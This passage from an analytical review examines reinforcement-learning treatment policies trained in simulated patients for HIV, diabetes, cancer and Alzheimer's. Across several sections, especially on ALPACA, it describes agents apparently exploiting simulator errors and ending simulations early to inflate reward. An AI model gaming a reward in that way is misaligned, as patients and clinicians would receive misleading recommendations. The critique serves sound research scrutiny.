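The largest test of treatment interruptions in people was the SMART trial, which El-Sadr, Lundgren and colleagues (2006) reported in *CD4+ count-guided interruption of antiretroviral treatment*. They randomly assigned 5,472 people with more than 350 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre to continuous or interrupted treatment. The interruption group stopped the drugs, restarted when their CD4 count fell below 250, and stopped again when it rose above 350.

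After an average of 16 months, 120 people in the interruption group had developed an opportunistic disease (an infection or cancer that takes advantage of weak immunity) or died, compared with 47 in the continuous group. The interruption group's risk was 2.6 times as high, and its risk of death from any cause was 1.8 times as high. Major heart, kidney and liver disease, which people associated with the drugs, was also 1.7 times as common in the interruption group, even though these patients received only about a third as much of the drugs, according to NEJM Clinician.

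SMART tested a different rule from the one the agent learned. The trial's rule relied mainly on the CD4 count. Patients restarted treatment when it fell too low, or at any count if they developed AIDS-related problems. The agent's policy used all six state variables and timed the breaks to build up killer T cells. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the agent's schedule would have failed, but it does reveal several problems with the simulator and the reward.

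One problem is that the simulator compared treatment interruptions with a much weaker continuous treatment than the SMART trial did. At the drug strengths used in the model, a patient without immune control who takes both drugs continuously still has about 12,000 copies of the virus per millilitre. In SMART, 72% of participants had 400 copies or fewer when they joined.

Another problem is that the simulator tracked CD4 count and viral load, but the reward gave one of them no weight and the other almost none. When El-Sadr and colleagues adjusted for each person's latest values of both, the relative risk of disease or death fell from 2.6 to 1.5, so much of the harm was associated with these two quantities.

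Some of the harm may also have come from processes that the equations don't contain. Of the 55 deaths in the interruption group, opportunistic disease caused only four, while cancers unrelated to HIV caused 11 and cardiovascular events caused seven. Kuller, Tracy and colleagues (2008), in *Inflammatory and Coagulation Biomarkers and Mortality in Patients with HIV Infection*, measured markers of inflammation and clotting in stored blood from the trial. Within a month, one marker of inflammation had risen by 30% in the interruption group and one marker of clotting by 16%, compared with 0% and 5% in the continuous group. People with high levels of either marker were much more likely to die. Adjusting for the markers reduced the estimated effect of interruption on death, but the remaining estimates were too imprecise to show how much of the harm the markers explain. The equations don't include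 blood vessels, cancer or death. They also include only one strain of virus, so the simulated drugs never stop working because of resistance.

### Which constants can a patient's records reveal?

The HIV model has 20 constants besides the drug strengths. Adams and colleagues took most of them from two earlier papers, and marked only four as estimates from human data and two as estimates from macaques.

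Some of these constants determine whether interruption can work. Adams and colleagues found that raising $b_E$, the maximum growth rate of killer T cells, from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the patient with a single stable state, in which the immune system controls the virus. Lowering it to 0.25 makes the bracket in the killer T cell equation negative for any number of infected cells, so the window disappears. If a patient with this lower value followed the agent's advice and stopped the drugs permanently after 380 days, the virus would return.

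A doctor would therefore need to know $b_E$ for the individual patient. Adams, Banks and colleagues (2005), in *Model Fitting and Prediction with HIV Treatment Interruption Data*, tried to estimate such constants for 45 people. They fitted a closely related model to the first half of each person's CD4 counts and viral loads, then used it to predict the second half. They didn't expect early data to determine every value, so they estimated eight constants and three starting values for each person and set the others to group averages. Of the five constants that determine the window, they estimated only $b_E$ for each person, and they had to do so without any measurements of killer T cells.

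The predictions were often good when the first half of the data included a treatment interruption. Among 11 people with exactly one such interruption, the model was badly wrong for only one person. When the first half had no interruption, the response to a later one was hard to predict. For one such patient, the estimated number of virus particles released by each infected cell was 18 from the first half of the data and 37 from the full data. A doctor may therefore have to interrupt treatment to find out whether interruption is safe.

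An agent can also learn about a patient while treating them. *Robust and Efficient Transfer Learning with Hidden-Parameter Markov Decision Processes* (2017) describes a method that found a good policy for a new virtual HIV patient, whose model had 22 unknown constants, after one episode (a complete simulated course of treatment). However, a real patient can't start again with the improved policy.

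*Summary Report for HIV Random Clinical Trial Conducted in 2009-2014* (Banks, Hu and Rosenberg, 2014) describes a small trial that used a later version of the model. The researchers randomly assigned 18 people with recent infections to no treatment, or to 12 or 32 weeks of treatment followed by a permanent stop. Only eight completed the study, so the researchers fitted the model to 16 participants and used its predictions as the outcomes. They found no detectable difference between treatment and no treatment. They say this agrees with their earlier predictions but is "far from conclusive". Because the outcomes came from the model, the trial also isn't an independent test of it.

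### Type 1 diabetes: dosing insulin

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject or pump it. High glucose damages the body over years, while a large overdose of insulin can cause unconsciousness within hours. The UVA/Padova simulator has equations for how glucose from a meal enters the blood, how injected insulin is absorbed, and how the liver and other tissues respond.

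In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests of automatic insulin-dosing systems. Developers still had to test their systems in people, so Liventsev and colleagues overstate the decision when they describe the simulator as an approved replacement for clinical trials.

The open-source version that most RL researchers use has 30 virtual patients, split evenly among adults, adolescents and children. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained agents to set the insulin dose from glucose readings. Compared with a standard control algorithm, RL roughly halved the median score for glucose-related risk, from 8.34 to 4.24, and cut the virtual patients' total time with low glucose from 4,610 days to six.

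*Offline reinforcement learning for safer blood glucose control in people with type 1 diabetes* (Emerson, Guy and McConville, 2023) trained agents on fixed records from the same 30 virtual patients, to avoid the dangerous doses that an agent tries while it is learning. The best method kept glucose in the healthy range 65.3% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the strongest alternative, without causing more low readings. This gain is much smaller than the other study's, but the two studies used different measures and comparisons, so their results don't show which approach is better.

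Both results depend on how strongly each virtual patient responds to insulin. Suppose an agent has learned that one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dl. To bring a reading of 220 to 120, it gives 2.5 units. If one unit actually lowers this person's glucose by 60, the reading falls to 70, the usual threshold for low glucose. If one unit lowers it by only 30, the reading falls to 145, which is still in the healthy range. Overestimating a person's need for insulin is therefore more dangerous than underestimating it by a similar amount, and a policy that does well on average can still be unsafe for the most sensitive patients.

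Diabetes offers far more data for estimating such constants than HIV does, because a wearable sensor can measure glucose every five minutes. But the sensor measures only glucose, so it can't show why glucose rose more than expected after lunch. The person may have eaten more than they recorded, absorbed the insulin slowly or become less sensitive to it. Sensitivity also changes with exercise, illness and the time of day, so yesterday's estimate may be wrong today. The open-source simulator uses the 2008 equations, which keep each person's sensitivity constant, so an agent trained in it never trains on patients whose sensitivity changes during the day.

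### Cancer: keeping some of the tumour alive

*Reinforcement Learning for Precision Oncology* (Eckardt, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) found that most RL studies of chemotherapy dosing had used simulated patients, often with simplified tumour models. Much of the recent work is on *adaptive therapy*, which tries to delay drug resistance. Continuous treatment kills the drug-sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones to grow without competition. Adaptive therapy pauses the drug while many sensitive cells are still alive, so that they compete with the resistant cells for space and nutrients.

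Doctors tested this idea in 17 men with advanced prostate cancer. They stopped the drug abiraterone when PSA, a blood marker of tumour size, fell to half its original level, and restarted it when PSA returned to that level. The median time until the cancer progressed was more than twice as long as in a group on continuous treatment. But the trial was small and not randomised. Browning, Crossley and colleagues expect results from the first fully randomised trial only in 2027 (*Adaptive therapy under parametric, structural, and measurement uncertainty*, 2026).

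Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty*, trained agents in a model fitted to those 17 patients and 15 others who had continuous treatment. The sensitive cells, $S$, and resistant cells, $R$, grow according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = r_S S\left(1 - \frac{S+R}{\kappa(1-\lambda u)}\right), \qquad \frac{dR}{dt} = r_R R\left(1 - \frac{\alpha S + R}{\kappa}\right)$$

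Here $\kappa$ is the largest number of cells that the body can support, set to 10,000 units, and $u$ is 1 when the patient takes the drug. Treatment lowers this limit by 95% for sensitive cells ($\lambda = 0.95$), so continuous treatment leaves at most 500 units of them. The constant $\alpha$ measures how strongly sensitive cells slow the growth of resistant ones. Its fitted value is 6, so one sensitive cell slows that growth as much as six resistant cells would.

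The case for adaptive therapy depends heavily on this constant. The table shows how fast a small resistant population changes in this model when the number of sensitive cells is held steady:

| Sensitive cells | $\alpha = 6$ | $\alpha = 3$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (continuous treatment) | Doubles in 82 days | Doubles in 67 days | Doubles in 60 days |
| 2,000 (with pauses) | Halves in 286 days | Doubles in 143 days | Doubles in 71 days |

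With the fitted value of $\alpha$, keeping 2,000 units of sensitive cells makes the number of resistant cells shrink. If $\alpha$ is really 3, the same policy only slows their growth, and if $\alpha$ is 1, it barely helps. Browning and colleagues use a different model, in which both types of cell crowd each other equally, as when $\alpha$ is 1. They still find that adaptive therapy delays progression in the virtual patients whose cancer would eventually progress.

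Each month, the agent trained by Xie and colleagues uses the history of PSA readings and treatments to decide whether to give the drug. In the fitted model, patients treated by the agent went an average of 50.4 months without progression, compared with 29.6 months under the trial's rule, with a similar amount of treatment. Gallagher, Strobl and colleagues had already reported in *Mathematical Model-Driven Deep Learning Enables Personalized Adaptive Therapy* (2024) that their agent more than doubled the time to progression compared with existing adaptive schedules, also in a model of prostate cancer.

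Neither agent has treated a real patient. One patient's PSA readings also aren't enough to estimate all the constants. The fit used separate starting numbers of sensitive and resistant cells for each of the 32 patients, but the same $\alpha$ and growth rates for everyone. Even the starting numbers are hard to estimate, because PSA reflects the whole tumour. A patient with 5,000 units of sensitive cells and 10 of resistant cells has almost the same total as a patient with 5,000 and 100, but under continuous treatment the second patient's resistant cells would reach any given level about nine months earlier.

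The best schedule can also differ between patients. *Adaptive High-Level Tight Control of Prostate Cancer* (2024) describes a virtual patient on whom the drug has little effect. For this patient, the best adaptive schedule was the same as continuous treatment from the start.

In other studies, the constants don't describe real patients. *Behavioral Cloning Outperforms Entropy-Regularized RL* (2026) uses a tumour model in which the researchers lowered the constant for drug toxicity from 0.10 to 0.08, so that the agent would face a real trade-off between cure and side effects. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, and in the study, imitating example treatments worked better than the RL methods tested. But a schedule that safely cures the simulated tumour may do so only because the researchers made the drug a fifth less toxic.

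### Training on many possible patients

When the constants in the equations are uncertain, researchers usually train the agent on virtual patients with many different values for them. The agent can maximise either its average reward over all these patients or its reward in the worst case.

These goals can lead to different advice. The invented drug in the first section was worth 6.34 if it halved the yearly risk of progression, 4.78 if it reduced the risk by a quarter and 3.83 if it did nothing, compared with 4.17 for no treatment. If the three possibilities are equally likely, the drug is worth 4.98 on average, so an agent that maximises the average would prescribe it, while an agent that prepares for the worst case would choose no treatment because 3.83 is less than 4.17.

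Xie and colleagues trained agents on a broad range of invented tumours and tested them on the 32 fitted patients. These agents did about as well as agents trained on tumours that resembled those patients. This suggests that researchers don't need to know exactly which mixtures of cells they will meet if the training range is wide enough. Xie and colleagues also proved a bound on how far such a policy can fall short of the best possible one. When four constants vary, the bound is roughly inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of virtual patients, so halving it takes about 16 times as many patients.

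They then trained an agent against an opponent that changed the patient's constants to make treatment fail. In this model, the agent did almost as well as the ordinary one when the original constants were correct, and much better when they had shifted.

The ordinary agent also lost much of its advantage when PSA readings were wrong by up to about 20%, and the rule from the trial was then only slightly better than continuous treatment. An agent trained with such errors performed nearly as well as it did with perfect readings. Real errors may be harder to handle because they can persist. An agent can average out errors that differ from month to month, but PSA readings that stay too low look like a shrinking tumour. In a simulation by Browning and colleagues, based on one real patient's data, PSA stayed about 20% too low for several months although the tumour had not changed.

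All these tests changed the numbers but used the same equations. Training on a wider range of constants can't prepare an agent for a process that the equations leave out. For example, no setting of the 20 constants in the HIV model would give a virtual patient a blood clot.

Cancer models have a similar gap. Adaptive therapy deliberately keeps a larger tumour in the body, which gives the cancer more opportunity to spread. Browning and colleagues added this risk to their model by assuming that it grows with the tumour's surface area, so that a tumour eight times as large spreads at four times the rate. With this risk included, adaptive therapy could be worse than continuous treatment. An agent whose reward depends only on delaying progression would still keep the tumour large, however many values of $\alpha$ it had trained on.

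## How is a simulator learned from patient records, and what does a policy learn in it?

A learned simulator predicts each visit from patterns in past records, so it can include processes that nobody has written equations for. If the records include blood clots, for example, the simulator can learn about them. But it also learns any pattern that links a treatment to good outcomes, whether or not the treatment caused them.

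### Learning to predict the next visit

Brady and Yeh built ALPACA around a forecaster called CAST. They trained and tested it on 12,984 visits by 1,905 ADNI participants. The participants' average age was 76, and 93% were white. Each person made about seven visits, on average nearly nine months apart.

For each visit, CAST receives 21 variables. They include scores for memory and planning, levels of amyloid and tau (another protein that accumulates in Alzheimer's), the volumes of several brain regions, age, sex and race. It also receives 17 yes-or-no indicators for medicines, $a_t$, and the time until the next visit, $\Delta t$. The forecast is then

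$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t, a_t, \Delta t)$$

Here $f$ is a transformer, trained to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted measurements and the real ones at the next visit. Many measurements were missing, so Brady and Yeh filled the gaps with estimates based on the other measurements. CAST therefore learned to predict some of these estimates as well as real measurements.

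One of the 17 indicators means "no medication", and the other 16 each represent a drug class. One class contains drugs for Alzheimer's itself, such as donepezil and memantine. The others include statins, blood-pressure drugs, antidepressants, painkillers and supplements. Each drug-class indicator shows only whether a person was taking something in that class, not the dose.

### Why small errors grow

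During training, CAST always predicts one visit ahead from a real history. In a simulation, it receives only the starting state, and each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. An ALPACA simulation can run for 22 six-month steps, or 11 years.

Suppose the model overestimates memory by 0.02 points at each step. If $e_t$ is the total error after $t$ steps, then

$$e_{t+1} = g\,e_t + 0.02$$

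where $g$ measures how strongly an existing error affects the next prediction. If $g = 1$, the errors simply add up, and the forecast is 0.44 points too high after 22 steps. If the model predicts slower decline for people with better memory, an overestimate feeds itself. With $g = 1.1$, the final error is 1.43 points, more than the standard deviation of memory scores in the data (1.16). With $g = 0.9$ it is only 0.18. A model that is accurate one visit ahead can therefore be good or useless after ten years, and the one-visit test can't show which.

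*EHRWorld* (2026) found this kind of drift when large language models simulated patients through a series of treatments. The simulated patients became inconsistent over time, even though the models had plenty of medical knowledge.

An agent trained in the model searches for treatments with high predicted rewards, so it tends to find ones whose rewards the model overestimates.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

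*MOPO* (2020) introduced a widely used defence, which was not designed for medicine. Researchers train several models on the same records, each with different random starting values or a different sample of the data. The models tend to agree about common situations and disagree about rare ones. Their disagreement, $u(s,a)$, gives a penalty on the reward:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

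The constant $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Suppose a common drug has a predicted reward of 0.05 and a disagreement of 0.02, while a rare combination has a predicted reward of 0.30 and a disagreement of 0.20. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent chooses the rare combination, because its penalised reward is 0.10 and the common drug's is 0.03. With $\lambda = 2$, the agent chooses the common drug, because the penalised rewards are −0.10 for the rare combination and 0.01 for the common drug. The choice changes at a $\lambda$ of about 1.4, but the formula does not determine the right value of $\lambda$.

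*MOPO* proves that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as any policy that stays where uncertainty is low, provided $u$ is an upper bound on the model's true error. In practice, researchers replace this bound with rules of thumb based on the set of models (*Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning*, 2024).

This gap matters a great deal for medical records. The penalty protects against scarce data, but if confounding made a useless drug look good in the records, every model would learn the same false benefit. Their predictions would agree, so the penalty would be small.

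The penalty can also make an agent too cautious or cause it to fail in other ways. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) notes that MOPO often can't match expert decisions even when the training data contain them.

ALPACA doesn't use this penalty, although it could. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combined it with PPO, the algorithm that did best in ALPACA, to train robots. Brady and Yeh instead end a simulation when any measurement goes more than three standard deviations from its average in the training data. This rule tests each measurement separately, so a simulated patient with a badly shrunken hippocampus and an excellent memory could pass. It also doesn't test whether anyone in the records took the chosen medicines together. The agent can choose from 65,536 permitted combinations,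 about five times the number of visits in the data.

### What the agents achieved in ALPACA

Each simulation starts with an invented patient, drawn from a statistical model of ADNI participants' first visits. At each step, the reward for a change in the memory score, $M$, is

$$r = 10 \times \frac{M_{t+1} - M_t}{0.42}$$

The 0.42 is an estimate of how much two scores from the same person typically differ because of measurement error alone. It is based on an assumed reliability of 0.91, because no precise figure existed for this score. The environment caps the reward at plus or minus 10. If the agent chooses "no medication" together with a drug, or selects nothing, it gets −10 and the simulation ends.

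Brady and Yeh trained four RL algorithms and compared them with three simpler policies on the same 1,000 simulated patients with impaired memory. The first policy gave no medication. The second, called the "clinician", was a neural network trained to imitate prescriptions in ADNI. The third followed a guideline-like rule, giving Alzheimer's drugs whenever the memory score was below −0.1.

| Policy | Total reward | Reward per step | Final memory score | Implied steps |
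|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3.38 | 0.27 | −0.46 | 12.5 |
| SAC | 0.18 | 0.01 | −0.76 | Too imprecise |
| A2C | −0.66 | −0.06 | −0.59 | About 11 |
| BDQ | −7.25 | −0.47 | −0.98 | 15.4 |
| Imitated clinician | −13.72 | −0.73 | −1.36 | 18.8 |
| Guideline-like rule | −15.10 | −0.79 | −1.42 | 19.1 |
| No medication | −17.81 | −0.95 | −1.53 | 18.7 |

The last column is the total reward divided by the reward per step, a calculation that Brady and Yeh don't report.

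All four agents beat the imitated clinician on average, although some individual patients did no better. The imitation reproduced a person's full set of medicines only 19.9% of the time. It got about 91% of the individual drug-class indicators right, but most people take few of the drug classes, so predicting "no" is usually correct. The imitated clinician's score of −13.72 is CAST's forecast of what such prescribing would do, not a measurement of what happened to real patients.

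### What the forecast tests could detect

Before training the agents, Brady and Yeh tested CAST on people whose records they had not used to build it. They gave it each person's first visit, then fed each prediction back in to predict the next visit. This was a good choice because errors could build up as they would in a simulation.

The researchers then compared the predicted and real changes between visits, using a statistic that measures how much two sets of data differ overall. They found no significant difference from one visit to the next (p = 0.39) or from the first visit to the last (p = 1.00). In a separate test, visits that resembled each other in a person's real history also tended to resemble each other in the forecast, with a correlation of 0.71.

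Brady and Yeh conclude that CAST captures how patients change. But a test can miss a difference because it uses too little data or measures the wrong kind of difference. To show that the forecasts are close enough, researchers would need to set an acceptable error in advance and then show that the actual error is smaller.

Even the p-value of 1.00 is weaker evidence than it looks. The test is designed for unrelated groups, but here both groups contain the same people with the same first visits, so they will usually differ less than unrelated groups would, even if the forecasts are mediocre. The test also compares whole groups, so it could fail to detect that a model predicted fast decline for the wrong people.

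For choosing treatments, the most serious limitation is that the test used the medicines each person actually took. A forecaster that ignored medicines could pass if people's other measurements predicted their decline well enough. But the agents choose different medicines, so their rewards depend on how CAST's predictions change with treatment, which the test didn't examine. Because of confounding, those changes may not match what would happen if a doctor changed the prescription.

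### Is the simulated benefit believable?

When PPO selected the medicines, patients finished with memory scores 1.07 points higher than untreated patients, a difference of almost one standard deviation. Their memory also improved on average, although their condition normally gets worse.

Trials of the approved drugs give no reason to expect this. *Using artificial intelligence to learn optimal regimen plan for Alzheimer's disease* (Bhattarai, Rajaganapathy and colleagues, 2023) describes the drugs in ALPACA's Alzheimer's class as easing symptoms for a time without slowing the decline. This is consistent with ALPACA's results, in which the guideline-like rule, which prescribes only these drugs, left patients just 0.11 points better off than no medication did. So roughly nine-tenths of PPO's advantage must come from something else, such as the other 15 drug classes or the way the simulations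 end.

Some of these common medicines, in the right combination, may protect memory far better than anyone has noticed. Brady and Yeh suggest that trials may miss benefits that occur only in certain subtypes of the disease. They present ALPACA as a way to generate hypotheses and acknowledge that it can't establish causes.

A more mundane explanation is that the agent exploited small errors in CAST's estimates. Suppose none of the 16 classes affects memory, but CAST's estimate of each effect is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 0.008 points per six months. An agent that prescribes every class with a positive estimate would appear to gain an average of about 0.4 × 0.008 points per class, or 0.05 points per step over all 16 classes. PPO's advantage over no medication is also 0.05 points per step once the rewards are converted back into memory points.

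An error of 0.008 points is tiny compared with the 0.42 points of measurement error between two tests. Measurement error alone could produce an error this large for any drug class with fewer than roughly 2,800 pairs of consecutive visits in the training data, which contained only about 7,800 pairs in all. This calculation assumes that the effects are independent and additive, which is simpler than how CAST works. It shows only that useless drugs could produce a benefit of this size in the simulator.

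### Did the agent gain by ending simulations early?

Another doubt is that PPO's simulations lasted an implied average of about 12.5 steps, or six years, compared with nearly 19 steps for no medication. Some simulations end early whatever the treatment, as when a patient who starts at 90 leaves the permitted age range at about 98. But every policy started with the same patients, so the difference must come from the agents' choices.

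When a measurement goes out of range, the simulation ends with a reward of zero for that step. Brady and Yeh chose zero so that agents would be neither rewarded nor punished for CAST's failures. But zero is neutral only if the patient would otherwise have stayed the same. An untreated patient loses 0.95 points per step, so an agent that expects a similar decline gets more total reward by pushing a measurement out of range.

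At the untreated rate, stopping after 12.5 steps instead of 18.7 would avoid a loss of about six points. Early endings alone would therefore account for a little over a quarter of the 21-point gap between PPO and no medication. They also make the final memory scores hard to compare, because PPO's patients had three fewer years in which to decline. Untreated patients would have reached about −1.28 after 12.5 steps, compared with −1.53 after 18.7.

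PPO's memory score also doesn't match its reward. Each reward is proportional to a change in memory, so the total reward should be proportional to the total change. The results for no medication, the imitated clinician and the guideline-like rule each imply an average starting score between −0.77 and −0.78. A rise from there to PPO's score of −0.46 should have earned about 7.4 points, but PPO earned only 3.38.

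The missing four points could have several causes, none of them reassuring. Memory may have jumped in the final step, when the patient went out of range and the reward was zero. At other times, it may have risen by more than 0.42 points in six months, enough for the cap to apply. Or the agent may sometimes have chosen a forbidden combination, which carries a 10-point penalty and ends the simulation.

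All of this is inferred from rounded averages, and the average of a ratio can differ from the ratio of two averages. Brady and Yeh could settle the question by counting how each policy's simulations ended, and by assigning an out-of-range patient the losses expected over the remaining years instead of zero.

They do argue, based on a SHAP analysis, that the agents weren't exploiting flaws in the simulator (reward hacking). The agents were more likely to choose no medication for patients with good memory and a larger hippocampus, and more likely to choose Alzheimer's drugs for patients with enlarged fluid spaces in the brain, a sign of shrinkage. These patterns make clinical sense, and an agent that ignored the patient's condition would not have produced them.

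SHAP shows which measurements influence a choice, but not why the choice earns a reward. An agent could give Alzheimer's drugs to the sickest patients and still get most of its reward from an implausible mix of other medicines. Brady and Yeh focused on just two of the 17 indicators and combined the results of all four agents, including BDQ, which performed much worse than PPO.

The agents also gave Alzheimer's drugs less often to patients with high tau. Brady and Yeh interpret this generously, suggesting that the agents had learned to treat early, while treatment still works. They cite a trial in which people with high tau benefited less. However, that trial tested donanemab, an amyloid-removing antibody that is not among the drugs listed in ALPACA's Alzheimer's class.

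### A coarser model of the same disease

Bhattarai and colleagues had earlier used records from 1,736 ADNI participants to learn treatment policies with far fewer states and actions. A decision tree sorted visits into 13 states, mainly by cognitive test scores. The agent had six options: two types of Alzheimer's drug, both together, blood-pressure drugs, supplements, or nothing. Its reward was the change in MMSE score since the previous visit.

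With so few states, the researchers could estimate transition probabilities by counting. They used policy iteration to find the best action in each state from these probabilities, and Q-learning to learn directly from the recorded visits. Their discount factor was 0.3, so a change three visits after the next one counted for less than 3% as much as a change at the next visit. This is a strange choice for a disease that develops over many years, because it puts almost all the weight on the next visit or two.

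Bhattarai and colleagues report that RL outperforms clinicians when there are enough data. The estimated rewards suggest a different reading:

| Policy | 30% of training data | All training data |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −2.93 | −2.82 |
| Policy iteration | −3.03 | −4.68 |
| "Clinician" | −2.93 | −4.57 |

Q-learning barely improved with more data. It overtook the clinician policy because the estimate for that policy became much worse. Policy iteration also got worse, and with all the data it did no better than choosing drugs at random (−4.65). The researchers produced the "clinician" policy by running one round of policy iteration on the recorded transitions, rather than by directly copying doctors' decisions.

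They then applied their models to an Australian study. Its medication data didn't match ADNI's, so they assigned each patient the treatment that the ADNI clinician policy would have chosen. But the recorded outcomes followed the treatments patients actually received, so this can't test whether the learned policy would help them.

Conservative Q-learning, a more cautious offline RL method, recommended supplements every time. It lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, and supplements appeared 4,573 times, compared with 418 for the most common type of Alzheimer's drug. A strong penalty for unfamiliar treatments may therefore lead an agent to recommend whatever is most common, while ALPACA illustrates how an agent without a penalty can find implausible benefits.

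### A cancer simulator that was too easy to beat

Murphy, Nasir-Moin and colleagues (2021), in *Patient level simulation and reinforcement learning to discover novel strategies*, built a simulator from the records of 225 people with ovarian cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public database. Each month, one statistical model gives the probability that the patient dies and another the probability of remission, both based on the patient's characteristics and current drugs. The agent chooses one of 107 drug combinations or no treatment, and its reward is the number of months the patient survives.

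| Who chose the treatment | Average survival (months) |
|---|---|
| Doctors, for the real patients | 26.4 |
| Agent, first 1,000 simulated patients | 32.3 |
| Agent, last 1,000 simulated patients | 42.9 |
| Agent limited to common combinations, first 1,000 | 43.4 |
| Agent limited to common combinations, last 1,000 | 45.5 |
| Rule based on clinical guidelines | 49.5 |

The starting figure of 32.3 months gives reason to doubt the large gain to 42.9 months. The agent had learned very little at that stage, yet its simulated patients already lived six months longer than the real ones. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that their survival model therefore needs improvement.

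The trained agent gave aldesleukin, an immune therapy, almost continuously. When the researchers allowed only combinations that occurred at least five times in the data, an agent at the start of training did slightly better than an agent trained on 200,000 simulated patients with every combination available. Further training of the restricted agent added only about two months, which was not statistically significant.

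Murphy and colleagues regard the success of the guideline rule as encouraging validation of both the simulator and the guidelines. It does suggest that the simulator captured some real differences between treatments. But this simple rule beat the agents by at least four months in the simulator, so the agents had not found the best policy there. The learning algorithm therefore limited the advice, as did the model.

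### Keeping the simulation close to the data

Other researchers have tried to reduce compounding error by using different models for common and unusual patients, or by simulating only a short way ahead. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, did both. One of their models predicts what will happen to a patient from what happened to the most similar patients in the records. This works well when there are many similar patients and badly when there are few. The other sorts patients into a small number of hidden states, which is cruder but more reliable for unusual cases. A neural network decides how much weight, $\theta$, to give each prediction for a patient with history $h$:

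$$p(o \mid h) = \theta(h)\,p_{\text{states}}(o \mid h) + (1-\theta(h))\,p_{\text{similar}}(o \mid h)$$

Here $o$ is the next set of observations. The researchers applied this to 32,960 people with HIV, with 312 possible drug combinations, and to about 18,200 people with sepsis. They planned only five steps ahead, or 30 months for HIV and 20 hours for sepsis.

On 3,000 HIV patients kept out of training, the combined model predicted the amount of virus more accurately than either model alone. For one patient, it correctly forecast that the virus would reappear briefly after a year and then become undetectable again. A policy without a simulator recommended switching to stronger drugs at that point, while the policy with the simulator kept the same treatment. A forecast like this can help a doctor check a recommendation, but the records could confirm it only for the treatment the patient received.

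*medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) built one intensive care simulator from the records of 21,233 patients with sepsis and another from those of 21,595 patients on ventilators. Hospital measurements are taken at irregular times, and a missing test can be informative because doctors order more tests for patients they are worried about. Each simulator therefore receives the time since each measurement and a marker for missing values. It compresses the patient's history into a list of numbers, called the *latent state*, and predicts how that state will change with treatment.

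The agent first learns from 50 steps of real history followed by ten simulated ones, and later from simulated sequences of 15 steps. Xu and colleagues varied the number of simulated steps in the first stage. On one measure, the sepsis policy scored 0.26 with five steps and 0.27 with ten, but only 0.22 with 30 and 0.24 with 50. They interpret the drop as the simulation drifting away from how patients really behave. However, an agent trained only on simulated sequences also scored 0.27, so the evidence that real histories kept the policy safe is weak.

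The medDreamer paper estimates that its policy would reduce sepsis mortality from 23.44% to 14.25%. That is a fall of 9.19 percentage points, though the paper's text gives 11.19. The relative reduction is 39%, but *World Models* (2026), a survey, gives 20.9% for the same system. The paper's 95% confidence interval starts at 14.6%, which is above its estimate. The estimate is also calculated from old records, and no patient in the study received treatment chosen by medDreamer.

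### Simulating scans and whole medical records

Newer simulators use richer descriptions of the patient. *CLARITY* (Ding, Zou and colleagues, 2025) starts with an MRI scan of a tumour. The model compresses the scan into a latent state, then predicts the state after treatment from the current state, the proposed therapy, the time until the next scan, and information such as age and genetic markers. It learns to make this prediction from pairs of scans taken before and after treatment. A second part of the model estimates the patient's risk of death from the predicted change.

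A large language model proposes several treatments, receives their risk scores, and suggests new ones. After several rounds, the system selects the treatment with the lowest predicted risk. Ding and colleagues report better survival prediction and treatment planning than earlier models in two groups of patients with brain tumours and one with breast cancer. They had not trained the model on one of the brain tumour groups, which makes the result more convincing. But predictions of who will survive are easier to check than predictions of how another drug would change survival. Repeatedly searching for the lowest score also favours treatments whose risk the model underestimates, as in ALPACA.

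*EHRWorld* simulates hospital records with language models trained on a new dataset of patient histories. Its models predicted long sequences more accurately than both commercial and open models. For one patient with a narrowed leg artery, most predicted measurements were within 10% of the real values. That shows good consistency over time, but this is only one patient, and many measurements change little during a hospital stay.

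Some researchers have begun to check whether a simulator's forecasts depend on treatment. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) describes a simulator whose predicted histories changed when the researchers altered the sequence of treatments. This shows that the simulator does not ignore treatment, which the main test of CAST could not show, but the predicted changes might still be wrong. The same review describes PatientWM, which predicts each state from the ordered history of earlier states and treatments. Its developers evaluated it on two versions of MIMIC and three outside datasets.

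The comparison is much easier with an invented disease, because its creators know what every treatment would do. *Reinforcement Learning with World Models for Optimizing Alzheimer's Disease Treatment Timing* introduced one called ALZWORLD, loosely based on experiments in which restoring NAD+, a molecule cells need for energy, reversed signs of advanced Alzheimer's in mice. An agent learned a simulator of the disease and used it to plan doses. Its schedules worked as well as aggressive fixed dosing and used less of the drug in total. The benchmark also reproduced several failures, including plans that depended heavily on how far ahead the agent planned and plans that exploited errors in the learned simulator.

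## When does a simulator show what a treatment causes?

To plan treatment, an agent needs a prediction of what would happen if it gave a drug, which can be very different from a learned simulator's prediction of what happened to patients who received it. In their review of medical world models, Liu and colleagues warn that illness severity, clinicians' judgement, access to care and patients' preferences all affect who gets treatment. A simulator trained on the resulting records may learn how doctors treated certain patients rather than how those patients would have fared on another treatment.

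### How a helpful drug can look harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at a hospital with the same infection. Doctors give a drug to most of the severely ill patients and to few of the others. The drug lowers the death rate in both groups:

| Patients | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (400) | 320 | 128 (40%) | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Mild (600) | 120 | 6 (5%) | 480 | 48 (10%) |
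| All (1,000) | 440 | 134 (30.5%) | 560 | 88 (15.7%) |

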